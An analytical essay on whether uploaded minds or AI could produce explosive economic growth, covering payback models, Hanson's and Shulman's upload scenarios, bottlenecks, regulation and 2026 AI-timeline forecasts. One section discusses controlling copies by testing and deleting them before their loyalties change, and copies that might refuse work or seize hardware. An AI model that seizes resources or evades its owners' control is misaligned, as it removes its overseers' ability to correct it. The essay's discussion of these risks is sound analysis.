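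If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, its output is multiplied by 2^0.3, a rise of 23 percent. Doubling the machines again adds another 23 percent, but the country now has four times as many machines to repair and replace. Eventually repairs and replacements use up everything the country invests, and growth from this source stops. Adding workers would keep it going, but more money doesn't make children grow up faster. Most growth therefore has to come from productivity, and output per person in rich countries has grown by only about 2 percent a year.

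If money could buy workers as it buys machines, a country could double both, get twice the output, and use the larger income to double both again. How fast this went would depend on how soon the investment paid for itself. Suppose the hardware for one uploaded worker, along with the tools the worker needs, earns back its cost in a year, and the owners spend all the income on more workers and tools. The economy then grows at a rate of 100 percent a year. It doubles in about eight months, sooner than a year, because each new worker starts earning at once and that income pays for further workers. In general

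doubling time = 0.69 × payback time ÷ share of income reinvested

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the hardware pays for itself in a month, the economy doubles in about three weeks. If the owners spend half the income on themselves, both times double. Wear matters too. Chips that pay for themselves in a year but last only about three would cut the growth rate to 67 percent and stretch the doubling time to just over a year. Hardware that wears out before it has earned its cost never repays it, and then copying adds nothing to growth, however perfect the copies are.

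Erdil and Besiroglu estimate where real costs might fall. They take an economy with no technological progress, in which investment buys both machines and AI workers, and find that growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that people save and invest. The cost is for chips and electricity. At 2023 prices, and assuming that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it comes to about $15,000 per worker. Saving a fifth of income would then be enough, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past. If chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year, people would have to save 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have. If the owners reinvested everything and the chips didn't wear out, the same model would give growth of 150 percent a year and a doubling time of five and a half months.

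The result depends heavily on how much computing power an uploaded brain needs. At 10^16 operations a second, people would have to save everything they earned for the result to hold. At Schons's estimate of 10^19, an upload would cost about $150 million, 10,000 times too much for a country that saves a fifth of its income. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing prices halve about every two and a half years, so closing that gap would take about 33 years.

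### Falling wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explores how copying would affect the uploads themselves by imagining an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without the original's possessions and perhaps in debt to whoever bought its hardware. If the lawyer thinks the copy could pay its debts and still find life worth living, she agrees, and so will the copy when the next offer comes. This continues until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the old ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

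Copying would therefore favour the few people who would make productive uploads and would work for subsistence wages. Their copies could soon outnumber everyone else, and lenders would speed this up by looking for the candidates most likely to repay. Hanson also expects selection to favour uploads who see deletion as mere forgetting. He thinks a family of copies that invests wisely will eventually outgrow one that copies itself recklessly, so he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

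Erdil and Besiroglu's figures lead to the same conclusion. The United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of equipment per worker. If a worker costs only $15,000, investment is most productive when 70 percent goes to workers and 30 percent to equipment, which leaves each worker with about $6,400 of equipment. With no change in technology, the economy would grow enormously, but each worker would produce only about 28 percent as much as an American worker does now.

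In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects an economy of uploads to double about once a month, with wages close to the cost of the hardware. He expects most uploads to work nearly all the time and to be near their most productive age, a subjective age of 50 or more. Firms would usually copy whole teams together. The economists Trammell and Korinek are less sure about wages in general, finding that they could rise or fall after full automation, depending on natural resources and the direction of technical change, among other things. With exact copies, though, it is hard to see why a client would pay a biological lawyer more than it costs to run an equally good upload, unless the client wanted a human.

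Biological people could still do well if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads or build their hardware. Hanson advised readers in 1994 to spread their savings accordingly. But many people own little except their ability to work. Hanson suggested taxing uploads to compensate people who lose out, and acknowledged that governments often fail to make such bargains.

The calculation also assumes that owners reinvest nearly everything. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that people's impatience limits growth today, while in a fast-growing economy the only limit would be how much wealth there was to invest. Few people would spend money that could double by next month. A fast upload might, because a month would feel like about 82 years to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human. To that mind, an economy that doubled monthly would seem to grow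 more slowly than ours does. Hanson notes that slower people would still be strongly tempted to save, so growth might depend on how much of the wealth slower people held.

### Many copies of the same worker

Copying could also make people work more effectively. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this idea in two 2021 essays. In *The Duplicator*, he points out that much of today's economy consists of people saving time for a few others with scarce skills. If the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna could copy herself, her copies could pursue every experiment she has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists. In the sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he imagines hundreds of copies trying different approaches to a problem. The most successful copy becomes the template for the next batch, and temporary copies can retire to a slow virtual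 life that costs little to run.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what happens if copies don't mind being deleted. People tire, get bored and spend a third of their lives asleep. A firm could save an upload at its freshest moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. A threefold gain would cut both the payback time and the doubling time to a third.

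Firms could also run controlled experiments in education by teaching a thousand copies of one engineer by a thousand methods. They could then copy the best student and repeat the process, building up gains with each round. Shulman calls groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims "superorganisms", and thinks they would outcompete uploads who cared about their own survival. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for the machines they all need to exist.

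That conclusion relies on copies continuing to accept deletion. Shulman cites the survey that asked philosophers about the teletransporter, but that question was about waking up somewhere else, whereas deletion means dying so that another copy can use the computer. He also thinks that some people already hold values that would let them accept deletion. If he is right, a firm might need to find only a few such people, because it could copy them.

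### Has growth jumped before?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Economies have never doubled in a month, but Hanson argues that the earlier jumps in growth would have sounded just as absurd before they happened.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
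|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| The next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Perhaps 2067 to 2120 |

Farming cut the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry cut it by about 140. Hanson divided the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors, and by a similar one for the step from growing animal brains to growing human numbers, to estimate that the next doubling time would be one to two weeks. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that earlier transitions took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time, so the next might take about five years.

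The industrial figure looks too fast. In the fitted model, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, which implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5 percent a year by then, but it grew by 3 to 4 percent a year in the decade before. Starting from a real doubling time of about 20 years would still give a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

A bigger problem is that Hanson fitted the history in two ways, and the gentler version has the better record. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold over the next century, while the version Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold. The actual figure was 37. Hanson's estimate in weeks comes from his preferred version, while the gentler one puts the next doubling time anywhere from a few weeks to four years.

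The data are also very thin. Most of the early figures are population estimates converted into output by assuming that people lived close to subsistence, and only two of them cover the time before 10,000 BC. A researcher who had fitted equations to this history commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He concluded that the data are so bad that it isn't obvious whether elaborate mathematics teaches us more than informal argument. Karnofsky thinks that continuous acceleration also fits the past fairly well, and that both readings allow for very fast growth. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. This history is a reason not to dismiss monthly doubling out of hand, but the explanation for how it could happen has to come from copying.

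### When better ideas pay for more researchers

The payback example leaves productivity fixed. In Karnofsky's account, productivity grew for most of history through a loop in which people had ideas, ideas raised output, and more output fed more children, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. Copying people would restore the loop. In his example, 100 people make 100 units of goods, making one more copy takes 10 units, and every 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 percent a year. If this continues, output passes 200 units in the sixth year, 600 in the tenth and 6,000 in the fifteenth.

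The example assumes that ideas never get harder to find, as Karnofsky notes. Economists allow for that possibility by writing the speed at which productivity rises as

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

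Suppose the number of chips is fixed and researchers find a way to run emulations with half the computing. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers, so L grows in step with A and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ+λ). Growth speeds up only if φ + λ is greater than 1, and its rate stays constant if the sum is exactly 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of productivity takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity in under eight years, so in practice something outside the formula would stop the growth first. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer and growth slows.

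The evidence depends on where economists look. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the ratio λ/(1−φ) is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which means that doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by only about 25 percent. Growth accelerates when the ratio is above 1, the same condition as before, so on this estimate the research loop falls far short of making growth accelerate.

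The ratio is much higher in some fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI software. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Nobody knows the figure for emulation software, but it might be lower because programmers can remove waste from an emulation but have to leave the person intact.

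*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same hardware run more researchers, from capability gains, which make each researcher better. In its model, lasting acceleration needs both, which is a further difficulty for uploads. They could become more efficient, but if, as Hanson assumes, people copied brains long before they understood them, the uploads' capability would improve slowly.

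Research doesn't have to pay for new uploads by itself, though, because ordinary output can buy hardware too. Erdil and Besiroglu show that with both loops running, growth accelerates if

λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

where β measures how output responds when a country doubles everything it can build. If output doubles as well, β is 1. With Bloom's 0.32, anything above 0.68 is enough. So ideas could keep getting harder to find, at the rate they have in the past, and an economy that could build its workers would still accelerate, unless land, energy or some other fixed resource pushed β below that level. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy with both kinds of feedback. Automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors is enough to make growth run to infinity within six years.

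The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that arguments for a singularity rest on growth assumptions without enough support. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) groups him with other sceptics who doubt either that growth would accelerate or that more intelligence would achieve much in practice. This is a good objection to the research loop, whose outcome depends on whether a poorly measured ratio is nearer 0.3 or 1.5, but a weaker one to copying, because the payback example assumes ordinary minds and no new ideas.

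### Tasks that stay slow

Economists usually object that production has weak links. If some tasks speed up and others can't, the slow ones take a growing share of time and money until they limit how fast the whole economy grows. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity in past data and mostly found that it was not near. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build weak links into a model based on American history. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Even in their fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then because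 it expects automation to come sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much growth weak links would still allow. If humans still did a quarter of all tasks, the others became almost free, and it were very hard to substitute one kind of task for the other, output would still rise about eightfold. If humans still did a tenth, it would rise about 32-fold. An eightfold rise within eight years is growth of 30 percent a year. But it is only three doublings, so weak links might allow a burst of growth and then end it.

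They also warn that "almost free" may understate the cost. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce.

Weak links are a better argument against today's AI than against uploads. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An upload of a mathematician could make those decisions. Uploads, if they work at all, can do every kind of thinking that people can, so the remaining slow tasks would be physical work, processes that take a fixed time, and services that customers want from a biological human. Karnofsky regards the lack of bodies as a minor problem, but physical work may matter more than he suggests because robots are expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu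 mention industrial welding robots at about $100,000 each, several times the cost of the $15,000 worker controlling them.

### Building takes time

In the payback example, new workers start earning as soon as someone pays for them. Real equipment has to come from a factory, and somebody has to build the factory. Chan and colleagues note that improvements in computer hardware usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If a fixed delay separates paying for equipment from its first day of work, today's new equipment comes out of the smaller income of an earlier time, and the growth rate has to satisfy

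growth rate = (1 ÷ payback time) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

With everything reinvested and no wear, this gives the following doubling times:

| Payback time | No delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 5.2 years |
| One year | 8 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| One month | 3 weeks | 4.5 months | 9.5 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, and the table is consistent with this when growth is fairly slow. Delays matter much more when the payback time is short. An economy that doubles every month would need equipment that starts working within weeks of being ordered.

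Fast uploads could shorten part of the delay. A design team running 1,000 times faster than humans could do a year of planning in about nine hours, and inspections and contracts would no longer cause delays. But concrete would still need time to set, and chip factories would still have to put each wafer through many physical and chemical steps. Erdil and Besiroglu use China as a benchmark. Its economy grew about 10 percent a year for a long period and reached about 15 percent at its peak. They think AI could plausibly help an economy double that peak rate. Hanson's monthly doubling would require much bigger changes in how people build things, such as factories that copy themselves.

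### Obedience and law

The model also assumes that copies do the jobs their owners bought them for. Shulman thinks firms could make sure of this by testing a saved upload thoroughly, putting it in staged situations and examining its software. They would then use only copies of that saved version and delete each one before its loyalties could change.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on *The Age of Em*, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's usual reaction to Hanson's research, "No way! Impossible!", followed by years of thinking about it. One of Caplan's objections to the book was that owners would choose the most docile people to copy, so uploads would be closer to slaves than to the wage-earners Hanson describes. This would be a moral disaster if uploads are conscious, but it would not slow growth much. Owners could reinvest everything the copies earned beyond their running costs,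 and nearly as much if they paid subsistence wages.

Growth would suffer if copies refused to work or took the hardware for themselves. In 1994 Hanson answered this worry by comparing uploads to short people, who could in principle kill everyone taller but don't, because they live among tall people and have tall friends. He recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and warned against treating them as property. The recommendation is sensible, but uploads, unlike short people, could double their numbers every month. If Caplan is right about what owners would want, owners would also have little reason to follow it.

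Governments might ban copying. Hanson expected strong opposition, since voters already object to competition from foreign workers. He argued that without a world government, a ban would only delay uploading until some other country allowed it. He thought the delay would also make the change more sudden, because hardware would keep getting cheaper. Shulman makes a similar argument. A country whose economy doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, while a country that banned copying would have grown by a few percent. The country with the ban would have to drop it or rely on the other's goodwill.

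Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain as a precedent. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery to keep its industrial methods at home, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. They expect limits on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, and they think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth. Uploading might be easier to control, at least at first, because scanning a human brain would take an enormous and conspicuous operation, and governments could watch a few such sites much more easily than every data centre. But once one scan existed, anyone with a stolen copy and enough chips could run it.

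### How likely, and how fast

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely, or very unlikely, to prevent growth of 30 percent a year. In their view, the objections are probably linked, because minds that could get round one bottleneck would help get round others. They conclude that, if AI can do nearly all the work people do, growth that fast is about as likely as not by the end of the century, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. In an earlier review, Tom Davidson put the chance at 30 percent.

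Their model depends only on what a worker costs and can do, so these odds should also apply to uploads as cheap and capable as the AI they had in mind. But growth of 30 percent a year doubles an economy in about two years and eight months, much slower than doubling every month. Erdil and Besiroglu also offer a rough rule for estimating the chance of unexpected bottlenecks. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one major new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. From this they get a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster, although they think the true chance is lower. Monthly doubling would be about 240 times faster than growth today, and the same rule gives about a 60 percent chance of a new bottleneck before growth speeds up that much.

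Very fast growth would also soon run out of room. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land on Earth. If an economy used land in proportion to its output, it would cover nearly all the habitable land after six doublings, which would take half a year at Hanson's pace.

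## Whether AI arrives before uploaded people

Erdil and Besiroglu built their growth model to study AI, and it does not require workers to be copied from people. If human-level AI comes first, it could fill the role that the singularity claim gives to uploads.

Hanson's scenario depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. For *The Age of Em*, he asked AI researchers how far their own specialties had come in twenty years, and most said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that pace, AI would take two to four centuries in total to reach human ability, so he expected uploads first. His estimate for AI now looks much too long.

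### Two sets of dates

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, moved its dates sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028. Schons's earliest date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and that emulation would not be of a specific person.

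Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself supplied about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues credit AI with making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November.

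They then extrapolated in several ways. A straight line through recent gains in AI's research judgement reaches the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027, though the date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company. Outsiders also can't check much of that data, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

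The group's dates have also changed a lot. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and the big jump came twelve weeks later. Since the dates move this easily, they could move back. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

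Some recent AI forecasts have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that its author made in January about the coming year. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative. Another, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, looked wrong within months, though the case was ambiguous on closer inspection.

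The prediction that AI will arrive before uploaded people is much safer than any particular date for either. Uploads would come first only if AI arrived about twenty years later than forecast and emulation kept to its most optimistic schedule. That combination is unlikely, because whatever delayed AI for two decades, such as a chip shortage or a war, would probably delay emulation too. Emulation needs the same chips and relies on AI to trace neurons.

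### How much research AI already does

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

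These success rates cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warned that part of the rise might come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A task of a few hours is a small piece of a research project. Some of the work that agents hand back as finished contains mistakes that are hard for people to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

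OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the people who worked on the first and largest stage of training credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training still credited people with everything. One person interviewed had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

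Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much of the work AI does. The scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The index doesn't measure whether the work goes faster or matters more.

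METR's figure comes closest to measuring speed, with the models improving 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but they probably overestimate their gains, and experiments still have to wait for chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing power among the possible constraints, along with tasks that are hard to automate and so take up a growing share of researchers' time. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said that overall progress would probably lag behind its activity figures for reasons like these.

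METR's estimate also covers only how well models do "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and much valuable work isn't well specified. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's researchers had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research now, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the rest of the world's mental work.

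### What an hour of emulated work would cost

Suppose engineers could start an emulation tomorrow. A high-end chip rents for about $2 an hour, so Schons's 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would still cost $8,000, or 40 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional costs.

AI agents are cheaper too. OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day in October, according to Infobae. The median researcher spent $2,400 a day, and the top tenth spent $23,000 or more. Even if the average were $23,000, an eight-hour agent workday would cost about $4,000, while eight hours of the emulation at human speed would cost $320,000. Agents often fail and may achieve less in a workday than a person, but the emulation would have to do about 80 times as much work per workday to match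 them on price. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each.

This comparison assumes that 20,000 chips are enough, which depends on updating each connection between neurons only when a signal arrives. A human brain has about 170 trillion connections. In a model where connections weaken with use and then recover, updating every one of them 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or some 200,000 of the chips. Memory would be an even tighter limit, because the chips would spend nearly all their time fetching data from it. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so almost all of these updates would be unnecessary. When a signal does arrive, the program can calculate how far the connection has recovered since the last one.

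That could cut the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50, and the number of chips would then depend on the memory needed to store the connections. Storing two petabytes at 80 gigabytes a chip would take 25,000 chips. Published tests of the method cover networks that fit on a single chip, so the saving across thousands of chips is a guess. Learning rules would require more memory for each connection and might raise the total to 40,000. Deleting the weakest connections might reduce it to 10,000, but nobody has shown that a simulated brain would still work properly without them.

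The limit of five times human speed is more open to challenge. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons, and simulating a tenth of a millisecond of their activity takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a chip has 20 microseconds for each of these steps, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it has only 10, which is too few for the arithmetic alone. Adding chips would leave each one with less arithmetic, at extra cost, and since a signal takes about a millisecond to pass between neurons, the chips might not need to exchange data at every step. The limit therefore applies only to one affordable design, though it is still far below the 1,000-fold speed-up that Hanson considers.

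### Compressing a person

If the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, an emulation would cost the same as a $200-an-hour professional after 13 to 19 years. AI would also become cheaper over that period, probably by more, because engineers can redesign it freely.

Defenders of emulation can reply that engineers would compress the emulations. Much of the detail in a neuron may make no difference to what a person thinks or does. One common estimate is that matching the brain's useful work takes 10^15 operations a second, thousands of times less than a detailed emulation needs. Engineers could run the full emulation, record its behaviour, and train a much smaller neural network to reproduce it, as AI companies already do with their own models.

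This would probably work best for the next few seconds of behaviour. Showing the small network how a person's beliefs change over a year would mean running the full emulation through a year of life. At human speed, that takes 8,760 hours and costs about $350 million. At five times human speed, it costs about $70 million. If the emulation is conscious, it would also have to experience that whole year to produce the training data.

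A network that copies only what a person says and does is a simulation, like Watts's hearing program, rather than an emulation. Chalmers's argument for machine consciousness relied on preserving the brain's organisation, which compression discards. Emulations can hardly compete with AI without being compressed, but the more engineers compress a copy, the weaker the reason to think it is a person, and the more it resembles ordinary AI trained on one human's output.

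### Uploading with AI's help

If AI arrives first, it could shorten the wait for uploads. It would probably take over tracing neurons, but much of the remaining work is physical. Someone still has to cut a brain into about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks, swell and stain each one, which takes four or five days, and then image it. If engineers could combine the fine resolution of expansion microscopy with the speed of the fastest light microscopes, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion and finish in a year, and four times as many would finish in three months.

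Some steps also have to wait for others. To learn how connections change, researchers might grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and then examine their chemistry. These neurons take one to three months to mature. A cautious team would then scan a mouse and check how its emulation behaves before slicing a human brain. If everything worked the first time, the whole programme might take six months, but a year or more is more likely.

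A superhuman researcher might find a better method. But any method has to extract petabytes of information from more than a litre of tissue at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and no known way of doing that leaves the brain alive.

On this reasoning, the date of the first upload depends mainly on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives around 2028 and people want uploading badly enough, uploads might exist in the early 2030s, well ahead of Schons's dates. People would then be able to become software sooner than most neuroscientists expect, in a world that AI had already transformed.

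### Could uploads keep pace?

Some supporters of emulation want uploads because of AI. In the announcement of Eon's fly, Andregg argued that, by default, a few laboratories will build opaque AI systems while everyone else hopes for the best. He argued that an upload would be free from illness and death, could "keep up with AI", and would already have human values.

The last of these is the most appealing, because nobody knows how to give an AI system human values reliably, while a faithful copy of a decent person would have them from the start. But a small error in the copy's learning rules might act like a drug that never wears off, and its makers would have to notice the effects in someone who was also going through something no human has experienced.

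The claim that uploads could keep up with AI is much weaker. Andregg argues that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but this comparison, like Kurzweil's similar one, gives little idea of how fast a whole emulation would run. An upload also starts at one person's level of ability, while AI developers release more capable models every few months. To match those models, engineers would have to improve the uploaded brain, and if Hanson is right, they could copy a brain long before they understood it.

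Uploads might have more time to arrive first if the world stopped developing AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. During a long pause, emulation would be one of the few ways left to add minds, and governments might pay $40,000 an hour for copies of people they trusted.

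If governments paused AI before it could do much neuroscience, however, emulation would take twenty years or more. If they paused it later, AI would be good enough to run a huge scanning programme, and the world would have to hold it back for at least the year that the programme took. A pause that collapsed halfway through would produce no uploads.

Emulation research might also speed up AI development. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that work aimed at uploading could first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods, since researchers would understand parts of the brain before they could copy a whole one. He thought such AI might be especially hard to make safe. He added that uploads would not remove the danger from AI, because somebody would still build AI afterwards, and humanity would have to survive two upheavals.

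Eon's plans fit Bostrom's worry rather well, because Andregg lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as a benefit of emulation. Opponents of emulation research add that teams short of data will be tempted to train the missing parts of a brain model to perform well, which would make the result more capable and less human.

Bostrom's argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now. The main advances behind today's AI, such as the transformer design and the discovery that models improve predictably as they get larger, owed little to neuroscience. If human-level AI is a few years away, emulation research is too slow and too small to have much effect on when it arrives.

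### Merging instead

Kurzweil also expects AI to come first. By his dates, it passes his Turing test before people connect their brains to it. He doesn't expect humans to race against AI, since the connection is supposed to stop it from leaving them behind.

Brain-computer interfaces are at an early stage. By October 2026, about a hundred people worldwide had received an implant in clinical trials, at least 21 of them from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, according to Infobae. Implants have let people with paralysis control computers, move robotic arms and communicate. But they mostly carry instructions out of the brain, and the devices Kurzweil describes would have to carry thoughts in both directions. The surgery is also too risky for most healthy people to want it.

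Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, hopes to avoid the surgery by using ultrasound. So does Bridge Neurotech, a start-up with $13.5 million that grew out of the same non-profit laboratory. Bridge's device would bounce sound off moving red blood cells and infer brain activity from the flow of blood. Blood flow reflects the combined activity of many neurons, a basic weakness the method shares with functional MRI. Neither company has announced a launch date or shown that signals picked up outside the skull are good enough to turn thoughts into actions.

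Even with better devices, the machine part of a merged mind might think a thousand times faster than the biological part. It would then have to wait whenever it needed input from the brain, and a competitor without a biological part would finish first. People could reduce the delay by letting the machine part decide more by itself. Kurzweil would say that the machine part is also them, but someone who doubts that would say that they had gradually handed over control.

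### If AI goes first

In 2025 the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They reason that AI research effort can grow many times faster than the number of human researchers, which can more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress across all of technology would then be ten times its usual rate. METR measured less than twice the usual rate of progress in one company's AI models, but that was during a period when people still did much of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect races to grab resources in space, which could start without uploads.

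If AI came first, growth could be at least as fast as in Hanson's scenario. AI workers would be cheaper than emulations and would not require scanning anyone. As AI learned to do tasks that only people can do now, those tasks would hold back growth less, just as with uploads. Factories, mines and power stations would take the same time to build in either case.

In Hanson's economy, uploads multiply because each copy earns more than its hardware costs. An upload that costs $40,000 an hour and competes with AI agents at a few hundred dollars would earn far less than it costs to run, so nobody would lend money to copy it. Uploads could exist only where someone chose to pay for them, at about $350 million a year each on today's chips. Much cheaper hardware would make them affordable, especially in an economy that AI had enriched, but they would still cost more than they earned. Their numbers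 would depend on how much wealth people held and how many wanted to upload. The third of the four steps, in which software people multiply because they are productive, would therefore fail.

Humans could still do well if they kept legal title to the companies that ran the AI, because they would receive the income and could decide what to build. But ownership depends on courts and governments to enforce it, and those might come to rely on the same AI systems. People with no shares would depend on taxes or charity, as in Moravec's mid-century Earth.

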